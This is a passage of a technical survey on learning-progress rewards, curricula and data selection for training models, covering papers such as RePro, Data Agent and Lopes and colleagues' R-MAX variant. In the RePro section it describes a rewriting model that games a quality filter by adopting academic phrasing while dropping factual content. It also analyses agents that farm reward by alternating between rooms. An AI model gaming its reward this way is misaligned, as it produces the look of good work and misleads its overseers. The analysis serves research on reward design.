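The experiments suggest that the reward captures more than difficulty. Gu and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters and compared four ways of choosing problems. Two of these, SEC and PCL, select by difficulty. SEC chooses among groups of problems by the average size of the advantage, which is 2√(p(1 − p)) for right-or-wrong answers with success rate p. PCL predicts success rates and picks problems near 50%. The table gives the best accuracy within 100 training steps, in per cent.

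| Benchmark | Uniform | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (finding a rule) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Actor-Curator did best on four of the five benchmarks, and uniform sampling did best on MATH500. Picking problems with a success rate near 50% clearly beat uniform sampling only on Countdown. Actor-Curator's lead is large on ARC-1D, but on AIME it is two of 30 problems. The results also use the best of several checkpoints, which favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates. The curator had no influence on the first 20 steps and increased the running time by 9% to 19%.

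When Gu and colleagues replaced the estimated improvement with the average size of the advantage and kept the rest of the method, performance fell. This is the most direct evidence that estimated improvement is a better guide than difficulty. But the test problems were the same kinds as the training problems, so the experiments do not show whether the curator would have ignored an easy but irrelevant set.

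### With a validation set and without one

A more direct form of target gain trains a model on the candidate data and measures its loss on separate validation data. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (Jha, Gupta and Nandi, 2025) groups a dataset into clusters of similar examples. An agent adds one cluster at a time until it has 5% of the data. After each addition, a 600-million-parameter model trains on a sample of the chosen clusters, and the reward is the improvement in its validation loss on a logarithmic scale. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then trains on the final selection.

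The small model trains on everything chosen so far, so the reward can reflect that two clusters are useful only together, though it goes to the one chosen second. Seven learning or search methods were tried with this reward. The table gives the larger model's test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | All data | Random 5% | Highest-loss 5% | Best of random trials by this reward | Seven methods, worst to best |
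|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 64.8 | 54.2 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 35.3 to 57.6 |
| GooglePlay | 68.1 | 58.3 | 21.9 | 59.3 | 56.5 to 68.4 |
| MetaHate | 83.2 | 72.6 | 84.0 | 72.6 | 50.5 to 94.0 |
| MMLU | 49.4 | 40.9 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.7 to 45.7 |

The best method on each dataset beat both random selection and selection by difficulty, and on two datasets it beat training on everything. On MetaHate, a hate-speech collection, it beat training on everything by almost 11 points. But the best method differed on nearly every dataset, and choosing it after seeing the test results exaggerates what a user could expect. Nine of the 28 results are below random selection, five of them on MetaHate, although Jha and colleagues say that all their learned policies beat the random and heuristic baselines.

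The fifth column separates the effect of the reward from that of the learning method. Picking the highest-reward selection from several random ones improved accuracy by 0 to 2.8 points over a single random selection. The reward therefore carries some information about the target, but little of it carries over from a small model trained on a sample to a larger model. The difficulty baseline was even more erratic, with the second-best result on ANLI and the worst on GooglePlay.

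*Data Agent* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses no validation set. Its agent selects examples throughout training, and the reward for each example is a weighted average of the model's current loss on it and the entropy of the model's prediction, with more weight on whichever signal varies more across examples. The reward doesn't subtract noise from either signal, so an example with a random label keeps a high reward however long the model trains.

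Yang and colleagues argue that entropy approximates information gain by measuring how far an update would move the model's prediction if the label were drawn from that prediction. When labels are random, updates of fixed size keep moving the prediction even when the model has nothing left to learn, as happened with the weight-change reward in Linke and colleagues' experiments.

Still, the method worked well on standard datasets. They tuned the language model LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, using half the data at a time. It scored 36.9% on the exam questions of MMLU, compared with 34.6% for random halves and 34.9% for all the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, they also tested loss alone, which is plain selection by difficulty:

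| Share of data used | Random | Loss alone | Entropy alone | Both, adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41.5 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 50% | 42.8 | 45.0 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| 70% | 43.1 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 49.4 |

The likely reason is the same one that made same-sample gain work in Graves and colleagues' tasks. These datasets contain few random labels, so a high loss usually means that the model has something left to learn. The training examples also come from much the same distribution as the test examples, so learning to predict them improves performance on the test as well.

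Yang and colleagues tested the method with wrong labels and corrupted images, and it beat random selection by more than five points. But for that test they added a third signal, which uses a separate model to measure whether an image matches its label. The result shows that a designer can add protection against noise, but not that the original reward provides any.

### When a good filter makes a poor reward

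All these methods choose data from a fixed collection. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) instead trains a language model to produce data by rewriting web pages so that other models can learn more from them. The rewriting model's reward combines the improvement in a quality score with three checks that the rewrite keeps the meaning, the structure and roughly the length of the original. The quality score comes from DataMan, a model that rates text on 13 criteria, such as coherence and topic focus, and gives an overall mark.

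DataMan was a worse filter for unmodified web pages than fastText, a simple classifier based on short word sequences, but a better reward for training the rephraser. Yu and Xiong tested the filters by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on the selected text and scoring them on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained on random pages scored 0.250, compared with 0.256 for DataMan's selection and 0.286 for fastText's. Models of the same size trained on a mixture of good web pages and rewrites from the DataMan-trained rephraser scored 0.297 to 0.299, while fastText was unsuitable for training the rephraser.

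With fastText as the quality reward, the score rose quickly and leveled off at a high value because the rephraser had learned to sound academic. One original page listed facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, including the number of deaths for each country. The rewrite said that the page "provides a detailed account of the casualties" and left out the numbers. A filter can rely on academic phrasing because it often accompanies useful content in human-written pages, but a generator can produce the phrasing without the content.

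Yu and Xiong also tried rewarding the rephraser for data influence, measured as how much training on a text changes a model's performance on a reference task. This reward is target gain, and it should be much harder to exploit, since a text is rewarded only if training on it helps. But the rephraser didn't improve. Its reward stayed low and finally dropped to zero, by which point the rephraser had stopped rewriting. Yu and Xiong suggest that the signal is too fine-grained to optimize.

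The training method makes this plausible. A filter compares different web pages, which vary widely in usefulness. The rephraser learns by GRPO from eight rewrites of the same page, which differ far less. As an invented example, suppose usefulness has a standard deviation of 10 units across pages and 1 unit across rewrites of a page, and the measurement has an error of 3 units. Measured and true usefulness then have a correlation of 0.96 across pages, but only 0.32 across rewrites. GRPO also divides by the spread within each group, so even when the eight rewrites are almost equally useful, it turns their measurement errors into full-sized rewards and penalties.

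A copy of the page passes all three faithfulness checks and does not affect the quality reward, so copying is the rephraser's safest choice when the influence signal is mostly noise. Yu and Xiong expected a rephraser without any quality reward to do this, so they left that case out of their tests. They also measured influence on a single partly trained model, although the rewrites were meant for models at every stage of training. A text that prepares a model for later material would earn little reward, like the numeral drills at the start.

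DataMan probably worked because its score is easier to improve than influence and harder to raise with a single trick than fastText's. It still needed the faithfulness checks. Without them, the DataMan score rose quickly while faithfulness fell, and rewrites began to include material that was not on the original page. Models with 400 million parameters scored 0.195 when trained on those rewrites, compared with 0.217 when trained on rewrites produced with the full reward.

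An exploring agent is often more like the rephraser than a filter, because its actions help create the data that determine its reward. It can switch on a television or endlessly produce easy patterns that no fixed list of tasks would contain. The Minecraft curriculum and the training-data selection methods worked with collections that people had already assembled, so their success is weaker evidence about an agent that can produce its own data.

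## What can be proved about the resulting policy

Experiments with fixed collections of data say little about an agent whose own actions produce the data, but part of that agent's behavior follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the agent measures every gain on one fixed distribution, such as the designer's target distribution. Let L₀ be the model's average loss there at the start, L₁ its loss after one update, and so on. The gains then add up to

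(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) + … = initial loss − final loss

because every loss in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The initial loss is the same for every policy, so the policy that collects the most total gain also ends with the lowest loss. Measurement noise does not change this if it averages zero, which excludes the biased gain on the sample just trained on.

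Gu and colleagues state their curator's aim in this form, as the sum of the actor's improvements under the evaluation distribution. The identity also helps explain why stepping stones are a problem. In the example of the unfamiliar numerals, the first visit brought no gain on the sums, whatever the agent practiced. But ten visits to the drills followed by ten to the sums lower the loss on the sums from 1 bit to 0.68. An agent that could plan 20 visits ahead would therefore start with the drills. The objective is right, but a good sequence is hard to find when its early steps bring no reward.

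The gains must keep their signs for the sum to work. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows what can happen otherwise. An agent must identify one of sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain adds up to 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's beliefs, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the best policy never learns the fourth bit. The second action earns more because the agent's beliefs move further in total when they change in stages.

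### Two rooms that interfere

The identity also fails when the data used for scoring change with the agent's actions. An example is the earlier network that can store only one room's pattern, so that learning room B erases room A. Its loss is 1 in both rooms before training, and afterwards 0 in the stored room and 1 in the other. The agent alternates between the rooms, and the table compares three ways to score the same updates.

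| Visit | Room | Gain on this room | Gain on the whole history | Gain on both rooms, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that scores each update on the room it is visiting earns 1 per visit forever by alternating between the two rooms. The average loss over both rooms falls once, from 1 to 0.5, and then stays there, so after 100 visits the agent has collected 100 units of "progress" while the average loss has fallen by only half a unit. A better reinforcement learning algorithm would not help, because alternating is the best policy for this reward.

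Scoring the model on the whole history, as Schmidhuber recommends, reduces the reward but does not eliminate it. If the loss is summed over all stored observations, the agent still receives a reward of 1 on every other visit, because each return to A adds another copy of A to the history, which the model then predicts correctly. If the agent divides the loss by the length of the history, the rewards shrink towards zero. Only the last column of the table follows the identity.

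Compression progress has the same weakness in theory, because the history grows between rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* constructs a description language in which every update after the first saves at least one bit, so every policy earns an infinite total reward and the totals can't be used to rank policies. In another language, the total is finite, but it comes entirely from correcting the agent's initial model.

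The paper also proves that an optimal policy for this reward can miss the only fact there is to learn. In the proof, an agent has two buttons. On the first press, one reveals an unknown bit about the world and the other returns a random bit, and every later observation repeats the first. The distribution of histories is the same whichever button is which, so if the compressor has no information about the wiring, a policy's total reward doesn't depend on it. If the button that an optimal policy presses first is wired to the random bit, the policy is still optimal, but the agent can never do better than guess the unknown bit. This shows that one optimal policy fails under one of the two wirings, not that every optimal policy fails, and the proof doesn't apply if the compressor is given the wiring.

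### What a discount gives up

Most reinforcement learning algorithms count later rewards less, which changes the result even on a fixed distribution. Suppose an agent has 21 steps and two sources to learn, and the target loss includes both. The quick source pays 1 nat at the first step. The slow one pays 5 nats at step 21, but only if the agent spends all 21 steps on it. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the slow source is worth

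5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.61 nats

at the start. The agent takes the quick source, has too few steps left for the slow one, and ends with 5 nats of loss it could have removed instead of 1. It would choose the slow source only with a discount factor above about 0.923.

Rearranging the sum shows what such an agent optimizes. With discount factor γ,

discounted gain = L₀ − (1 − γ) × (L₁ + γL₂ + γ²L₃ + …)

The agent minimizes a weighted average of its losses during learning, with most of the weight on the early ones. In the example, losses from step 21 onwards get only 12% of the weight. This is a reasonable aim for an agent that has to use its model while it learns, but not for a designer who cares only about the final model. Schmidhuber's formal theory avoids the problem, but his 1991 system used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that discounts future rewards.

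A discount can also help. In another example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, an alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent can inspect the machine at the start to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or it can just wait. Over an infinite life, every policy gains 2 bits on average, so the undiscounted total gives no reason to inspect. But at any finite time, an agent that skipped the inspection and has heard no alarm can't rule out a later one. Any discount below 1 favors inspecting because the information arrives sooner.

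### A reward that fades as the agent learns

Even with the right objective, an agent needs an algorithm that can find the best policy. The usual guarantees for reinforcement learning assume a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, under fixed rules. A learning-progress reward also depends on the world model, which changes as it learns. Opening the same box in the same room may give a reward of 1 nat on the first visit and zero on the hundredth, and a policy whose only input is the room cannot distinguish these visits.

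In principle, the designer could add the model's weights and stored data to the state, which would make the reward a fixed function again. But a model with a million weights will practically never return to the same state, and to predict its rewards, the policy would have to learn how the model's training works.

Without that information, the agent's estimates lag behind. Suppose it moves its estimate of a source's value 10% of the way towards each new reward. If the source has long given a reward of 1, and the reward drops to 0 when the model masters it, the estimate takes 22 visits to fall below 0.1. An estimate that is too low is harder to correct. If a source has given no reward so far but has just become learnable, the agent has little reason to return to it.

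Schmidhuber says that a good algorithm must detect when a reward is declining and predict the decline, which traditional algorithms are not guaranteed to do. Declining rewards caused no trouble in the small environment of his 1991 experiments because the agent kept updating its estimates from recent experience. He concedes that he chose the speed of those updates heuristically, without theoretical justification.

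He turns to two idealized agents for a guarantee. Marcus Hutter's AIXI weights all computable environments and picks the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward up to some horizon. Its average reward approaches that of an agent that knows the true environment, if a single policy can achieve this in every environment under consideration. A class of environments that includes both wirings of the two buttons fails this condition if a wrong first press permanently lowers reward. AIXI also needs unlimited computation. A computable version exists, but it may be slower by an enormous constant factor.

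The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's own proposal, starts with an ordinary learning algorithm, searches for proofs about its own code, and rewrites part of that code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. Schmidhuber acknowledges that neither design solves the practical problem of how best to use a fixed number of computations per second.

Both designs aim to maximize the sum of whatever future intrinsic rewards the designer chooses. Given the room-by-room reward above, AIXI would learn to alternate between the two rooms. Its optimality solves the problem of a fading reward but does not connect the reward to a target distribution.

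### Following the steepest learning curve

Some guarantees can be proved for much simpler agents if the sources do not affect each other. Suppose each source's gain depends only on how often the agent has used that source, and shrinks with every use. Then an agent that always takes the largest available gain collects at least as much in total as it would with any other sequence of choices of the same length. If it measures gains on the target distribution, it also reaches the lowest target loss possible in that number of steps.

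The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) discusses this case as the "strategic student" problem, in which a student divides limited time among topics. If the student knows the learning curves and they show diminishing returns, studying the topic with the steepest curve is close to optimal. The survey treats this result as support for the learning-progress heuristic.

A real agent has to estimate the gains while they shrink. Work on "rotting bandits" studies this problem for rewards in general. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) measures a learner's regret as the reward it misses compared with the best division of visits among the sources. This comparison is more demanding than the usual one with the best single source, and it suits learning progress better because no single source stays worth learning.

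The guarantee depends on how rewards decline. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) notes that taking the largest current reward is optimal if all rewards decline only with use, or if they all decline only with time. When the two kinds are mixed, every learner's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. For example, suppose a live demonstration gives a reward of 0.5 per round for the first ten rounds and then ends, while a textbook gives 0.6 on each of its first ten visits, whenever they occur. Over 20 rounds, an agent that always takes the larger reward reads the textbook first, misses the demonstration and gets a total reward of 6. Watching the demonstration first would have given 11, but the agent cannot know in advance which source will disappear.

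Rewards that recover cause another problem. In an example from *Linear Bandits with Memory* (2023), an action gives less reward the more often the agent has taken it recently. With four actions and one choice of settings, an agent that always picks the highest immediate reward repeats the same action and gets 1/16 per round. An agent that cycles through all four gets 1 every fourth round and nothing in the others, which averages 1/4 per round, four times as much. The learning-progress reward from a source recovers in a similar way when the network forgets what it learned there. The policy that collects more reward would let the network forget and then collect the reward for relearning, much like the agent that alternated between the two rooms.

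The rule also fails for sources that take time to produce progress. A student who always follows the steepest curve never starts on the slow source from the discounting example, because its curve is flat for the first 20 steps.

### Progress as a test of what the agent knows

The strongest positive result about an exploring agent uses learning progress in a different role. *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) modifies R-MAX, an algorithm for worlds with a finite number of states and actions. R-MAX counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Once the count for a state-action pair reaches a threshold, the agent treats the pair as "known" and trusts its model there. It assumes that every other pair gives the highest possible reward. It then computes the best policy under these assumptions,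 which leads it either to real reward or to a pair it doesn't know yet.

R-MAX is PAC-MDP efficient. This means that, with high probability, the number of steps on which its policy is worse than the best policy by more than a chosen margin grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. But the guarantee requires that the number of visits after which R-MAX treats a state-action pair as known be high enough for any possible environment. With ten states, five actions and cautious settings, this threshold exceeds a million visits per pair, even for actions that always have the same outcome.

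Lopes and colleagues replaced the count with a measurement of progress. They leave out one recorded outcome at a time, predict it from the others for the same state and action, and average the losses. This is leave-one-out cross-validation, and it avoids scoring a model on the data it has just fitted. The test for each pair is

score = average loss without the last k outcomes − average loss with them + α × spread of the individual losses

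where the spread is a standard deviation and k was 10 in the experiments. A pair counts as known when its score is below a threshold. A second algorithm uses the same score to set the size of an exploration bonus.

The guarantee for the modified R-MAX rests on four lemmas, all for a learner that counts outcomes in a world that doesn't change:

1. The expected progress shrinks in proportion to 1/n² after n visits.
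2. If the expected progress is small enough, the model's error is small.
3. If the measured progress plus the spread term is small enough, the expected progress is also small, with high probability.
4. Some threshold therefore makes the modified R-MAX PAC-MDP efficient.

The approach avoids much of the trouble with fading rewards because the agent uses progress only to decide which pairs count as known, rather than adding it up. The agent recomputes its plan when a pair changes status. The guarantee covers the reward the task provides, not the accuracy of the world model everywhere, so an agent may satisfy it while ignoring parts of the world that cannot improve its reward.

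The argument for the fourth lemma shows that known pairs have accurate models, but it doesn't show that pairs become known after a reasonable number of visits, which efficiency also requires. The formula uses the spread of individual losses, which need not shrink with more visits. If an action leads to one state 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, the losses settle at about 0.11 and 2.30 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.66. If α is 1, a threshold below 0.66 would keep the agent exploring this action forever. Dividing the variance by the number of visits would fix this, since the uncertainty of an average does shrink. The spread term would then fall much more slowly than the progress term, so it would mostly determine when a pair becomes known. The rule would act like requiring a minimum number of visits, with a higher minimum for noisier actions, which is close to one of the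 uses Lopes and colleagues suggest for it.

The experiments used a world of 25 states and five actions, with 20 runs per method. The agent had to reach a goal with a reward of 1 while avoiding several states with a penalty of 0.1. Some states had very unpredictable outcomes, and the best route to the goal went around them. The comparison included a Bayesian method that gives a bonus for rarely tried actions, an agent that sometimes acts at random, and R-MAX.

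| Condition | Visit-based methods | Progress-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct thresholds and prior | found the best policy | found it in moderately more steps |
| Wrong thresholds and prior | did not find it | found it |
| One state's outcomes changed after 900 steps | did not adapt | explored again and adapted |

The progress-based methods received no prior information in any condition, so matching methods that had good prior information in the first condition is a good result. Even in that condition, the agent that sometimes acted at random didn't find the best policy in reasonable time.

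None of the lemmas covers the third condition, and the formula gives a misleading signal there. Suppose an action has led to the same state 90 times and then leads to a different one 10 times. With two possible outcomes and a count of one added to each, the average leave-one-out loss rises from 0.01 to 0.34 nats, so the measured progress is −0.32. It is negative because the two averages cover different data. Lopes and colleagues also give an approximate version that scores the old and new models on the same complete data, which gives +0.14. The two versions agree on average in a stable world but have opposite signs just after a change. With the first version, only the spread term, which jumps to 0.66 times α, can make the agent explore again.

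### When small progress means small error

The second lemma matters most for the question of learnability, because it lets the agent infer from a lack of progress that it has little left to learn. For a learner that counts outcomes, this works because the error follows a known curve. After n visits to an action with S possible outcomes, the expected reducible loss is about (S − 1)/2n nats. The gain from the last k visits is then about k(S − 1)/2n², and eliminating n gives

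remaining error ≈ √(progress × (S − 1) ÷ 2k)

The agent can therefore infer the remaining error from its progress, but it must measure that progress very precisely. With two outcomes and k = 10, an error of 0.001 nats corresponds to progress of only 0.00002 nats.

Even a counting learner can break the rule in its first few visits, because its error can rise before it falls. The proof sketch concerns only large n. Suppose a learner starts with a forecast of one half for a fair coin. That forecast is perfect, and the first tosses move it away from one half. The expected error peaks at 0.072 nats after two tosses and falls by less than 0.001 with the third. Requiring a minimum number of visits would exclude such cases.

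For a neural network, waiting longer may not help. If each update removes at least a fixed share of the removable loss, the remaining error is at most the progress divided by that share. In the numeral drills, every visit closes 10% of the gap, so the error left is always nine times the latest gain. On a plateau the share is zero, so progress puts no limit on the error. The sums stay at a loss of 1 bit, with zero progress, for as long as the agent practices nothing else. Progress was also zero and the error large for the 21 obtainable Minecraft items that Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent never learned to collect.

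Lopes and colleagues want an agent to ignore what is still too difficult. In their example, a household robot can't learn to repair a cupboard before it can handle tools. Ignoring the cupboard at first is sensible, but their rule would label it "known", and the planner would then rely on a bad model of it. The robot would also need a reason to try the cupboard again after learning to use tools. If the model learns each state-action pair separately, the cupboard's score can't change until the robot goes back to it.

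### Later guarantees

Later theorems cover several different objectives, and few of them are about an agent rewarded for its own falling loss.

Xu and Tewari (2021), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning*, studied the loss on a target task directly. A linear model with d weights learns from N samples, which a scheduler can take from several sources. Training on one source alone leaves a target error of roughly

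squared distance between source and target + d × noise variance ÷ N

When d is 10, a source with squared distance 0.5 and noise variance 1 is better than a perfectly relevant source with noise variance 4 if there are fewer than 60 samples, and worse if there are more. Xu and Tewari prove that always picking the source with the highest exact target gain achieves the best possible error, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

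This supports target gain, but under favorable conditions. The scheduler needs the value of each gain before it draws the sample, and Xu and Tewari leave the case of inaccurate estimates open. In their setting, the order of the samples does not affect the best error, which rules out stepping stones. They also say it is unclear in general whether picking the largest immediate gain gives the best total.

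They also prove that not knowing which source is relevant adds error. If one source is identical to the target and another is not, no algorithm can identify the matching source without target data. With target data, finding the right source adds an error that grows with the logarithm of the number of sources. Learning the target from scratch gives an error that grows with the number of weights, so finding a good source can still give a much smaller error.

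*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) bounds the error on a fixed distribution of prompts for a model that learns from worked-out reasoning. The learner obtains these solutions through resource-intensive queries, made in rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required, so going from 1% error to 0.01% roughly doubles it. The proof bounds the error directly and does not use progress as a reward.

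Gu and colleagues instead prove a regret bound for their curator. Over T rounds, an idealized version of it falls short of choosing the best available problem every time by at most the order of

T^(2/3) × V^(1/3)

where V is the total change in the problems' usefulness during training. The average shortfall per round shrinks if V grows more slowly than T. The bound omits the cost of the random exploration that the algorithm requires.

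Low regret doesn't guarantee a good final model, because the comparison uses the actor produced by the curator's own choices. In the numeral example, suppose the evaluation distribution contains only the sums and the curator makes the model practice only coin tosses. Every source has zero usefulness in every round, so the curator's regret is zero, yet the loss on the sums stays at 1 bit when a better curriculum would have reduced it to 0.68. The regret bound doesn't count later improvements that a different earlier choice would have made possible.

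*Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for a program that chooses among several rules for selecting training data. The program's reward is the improvement in performance on validation data, so it is closer to target gain. The theorem is again about regret in choosing the rules.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves a stronger result about information gain for exploring agents. A policy is completely exploring if the data the agent eventually collects are enough to reproduce, as closely as desired, the results of any finite experiment it could have run from the start. If there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some initial probability, and at least one completely exploring policy exists, then the policies with the highest undiscounted information gain are exactly the completely exploring ones. This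 is again because the gains add up, this time to the total fall in the agent's uncertainty about the world. The theorem assumes exact Bayesian beliefs and a perfectly optimized policy, but an agent that relies on a sequence model's predictions generally cannot compute its information gain exactly.

*SOMBRL* (2025) provides a rate for an agent that plans to visit the places where its model is most uncertain. After N episodes, the largest uncertainty that any policy could still encounter is at most of the order of

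√(Γ³ ÷ N)

where Γ measures how much N episodes could reveal about the environment. The bound shrinks only if Γ grows more slowly than the cube root of N. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the uncertainty. Because the bound holds for every policy, it also covers target data that some policy in the same environment would produce, even if the designer chooses that policy after training. But the agent's reward is the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so the theorem does not extend to an agent that measures how far its loss has fallen.
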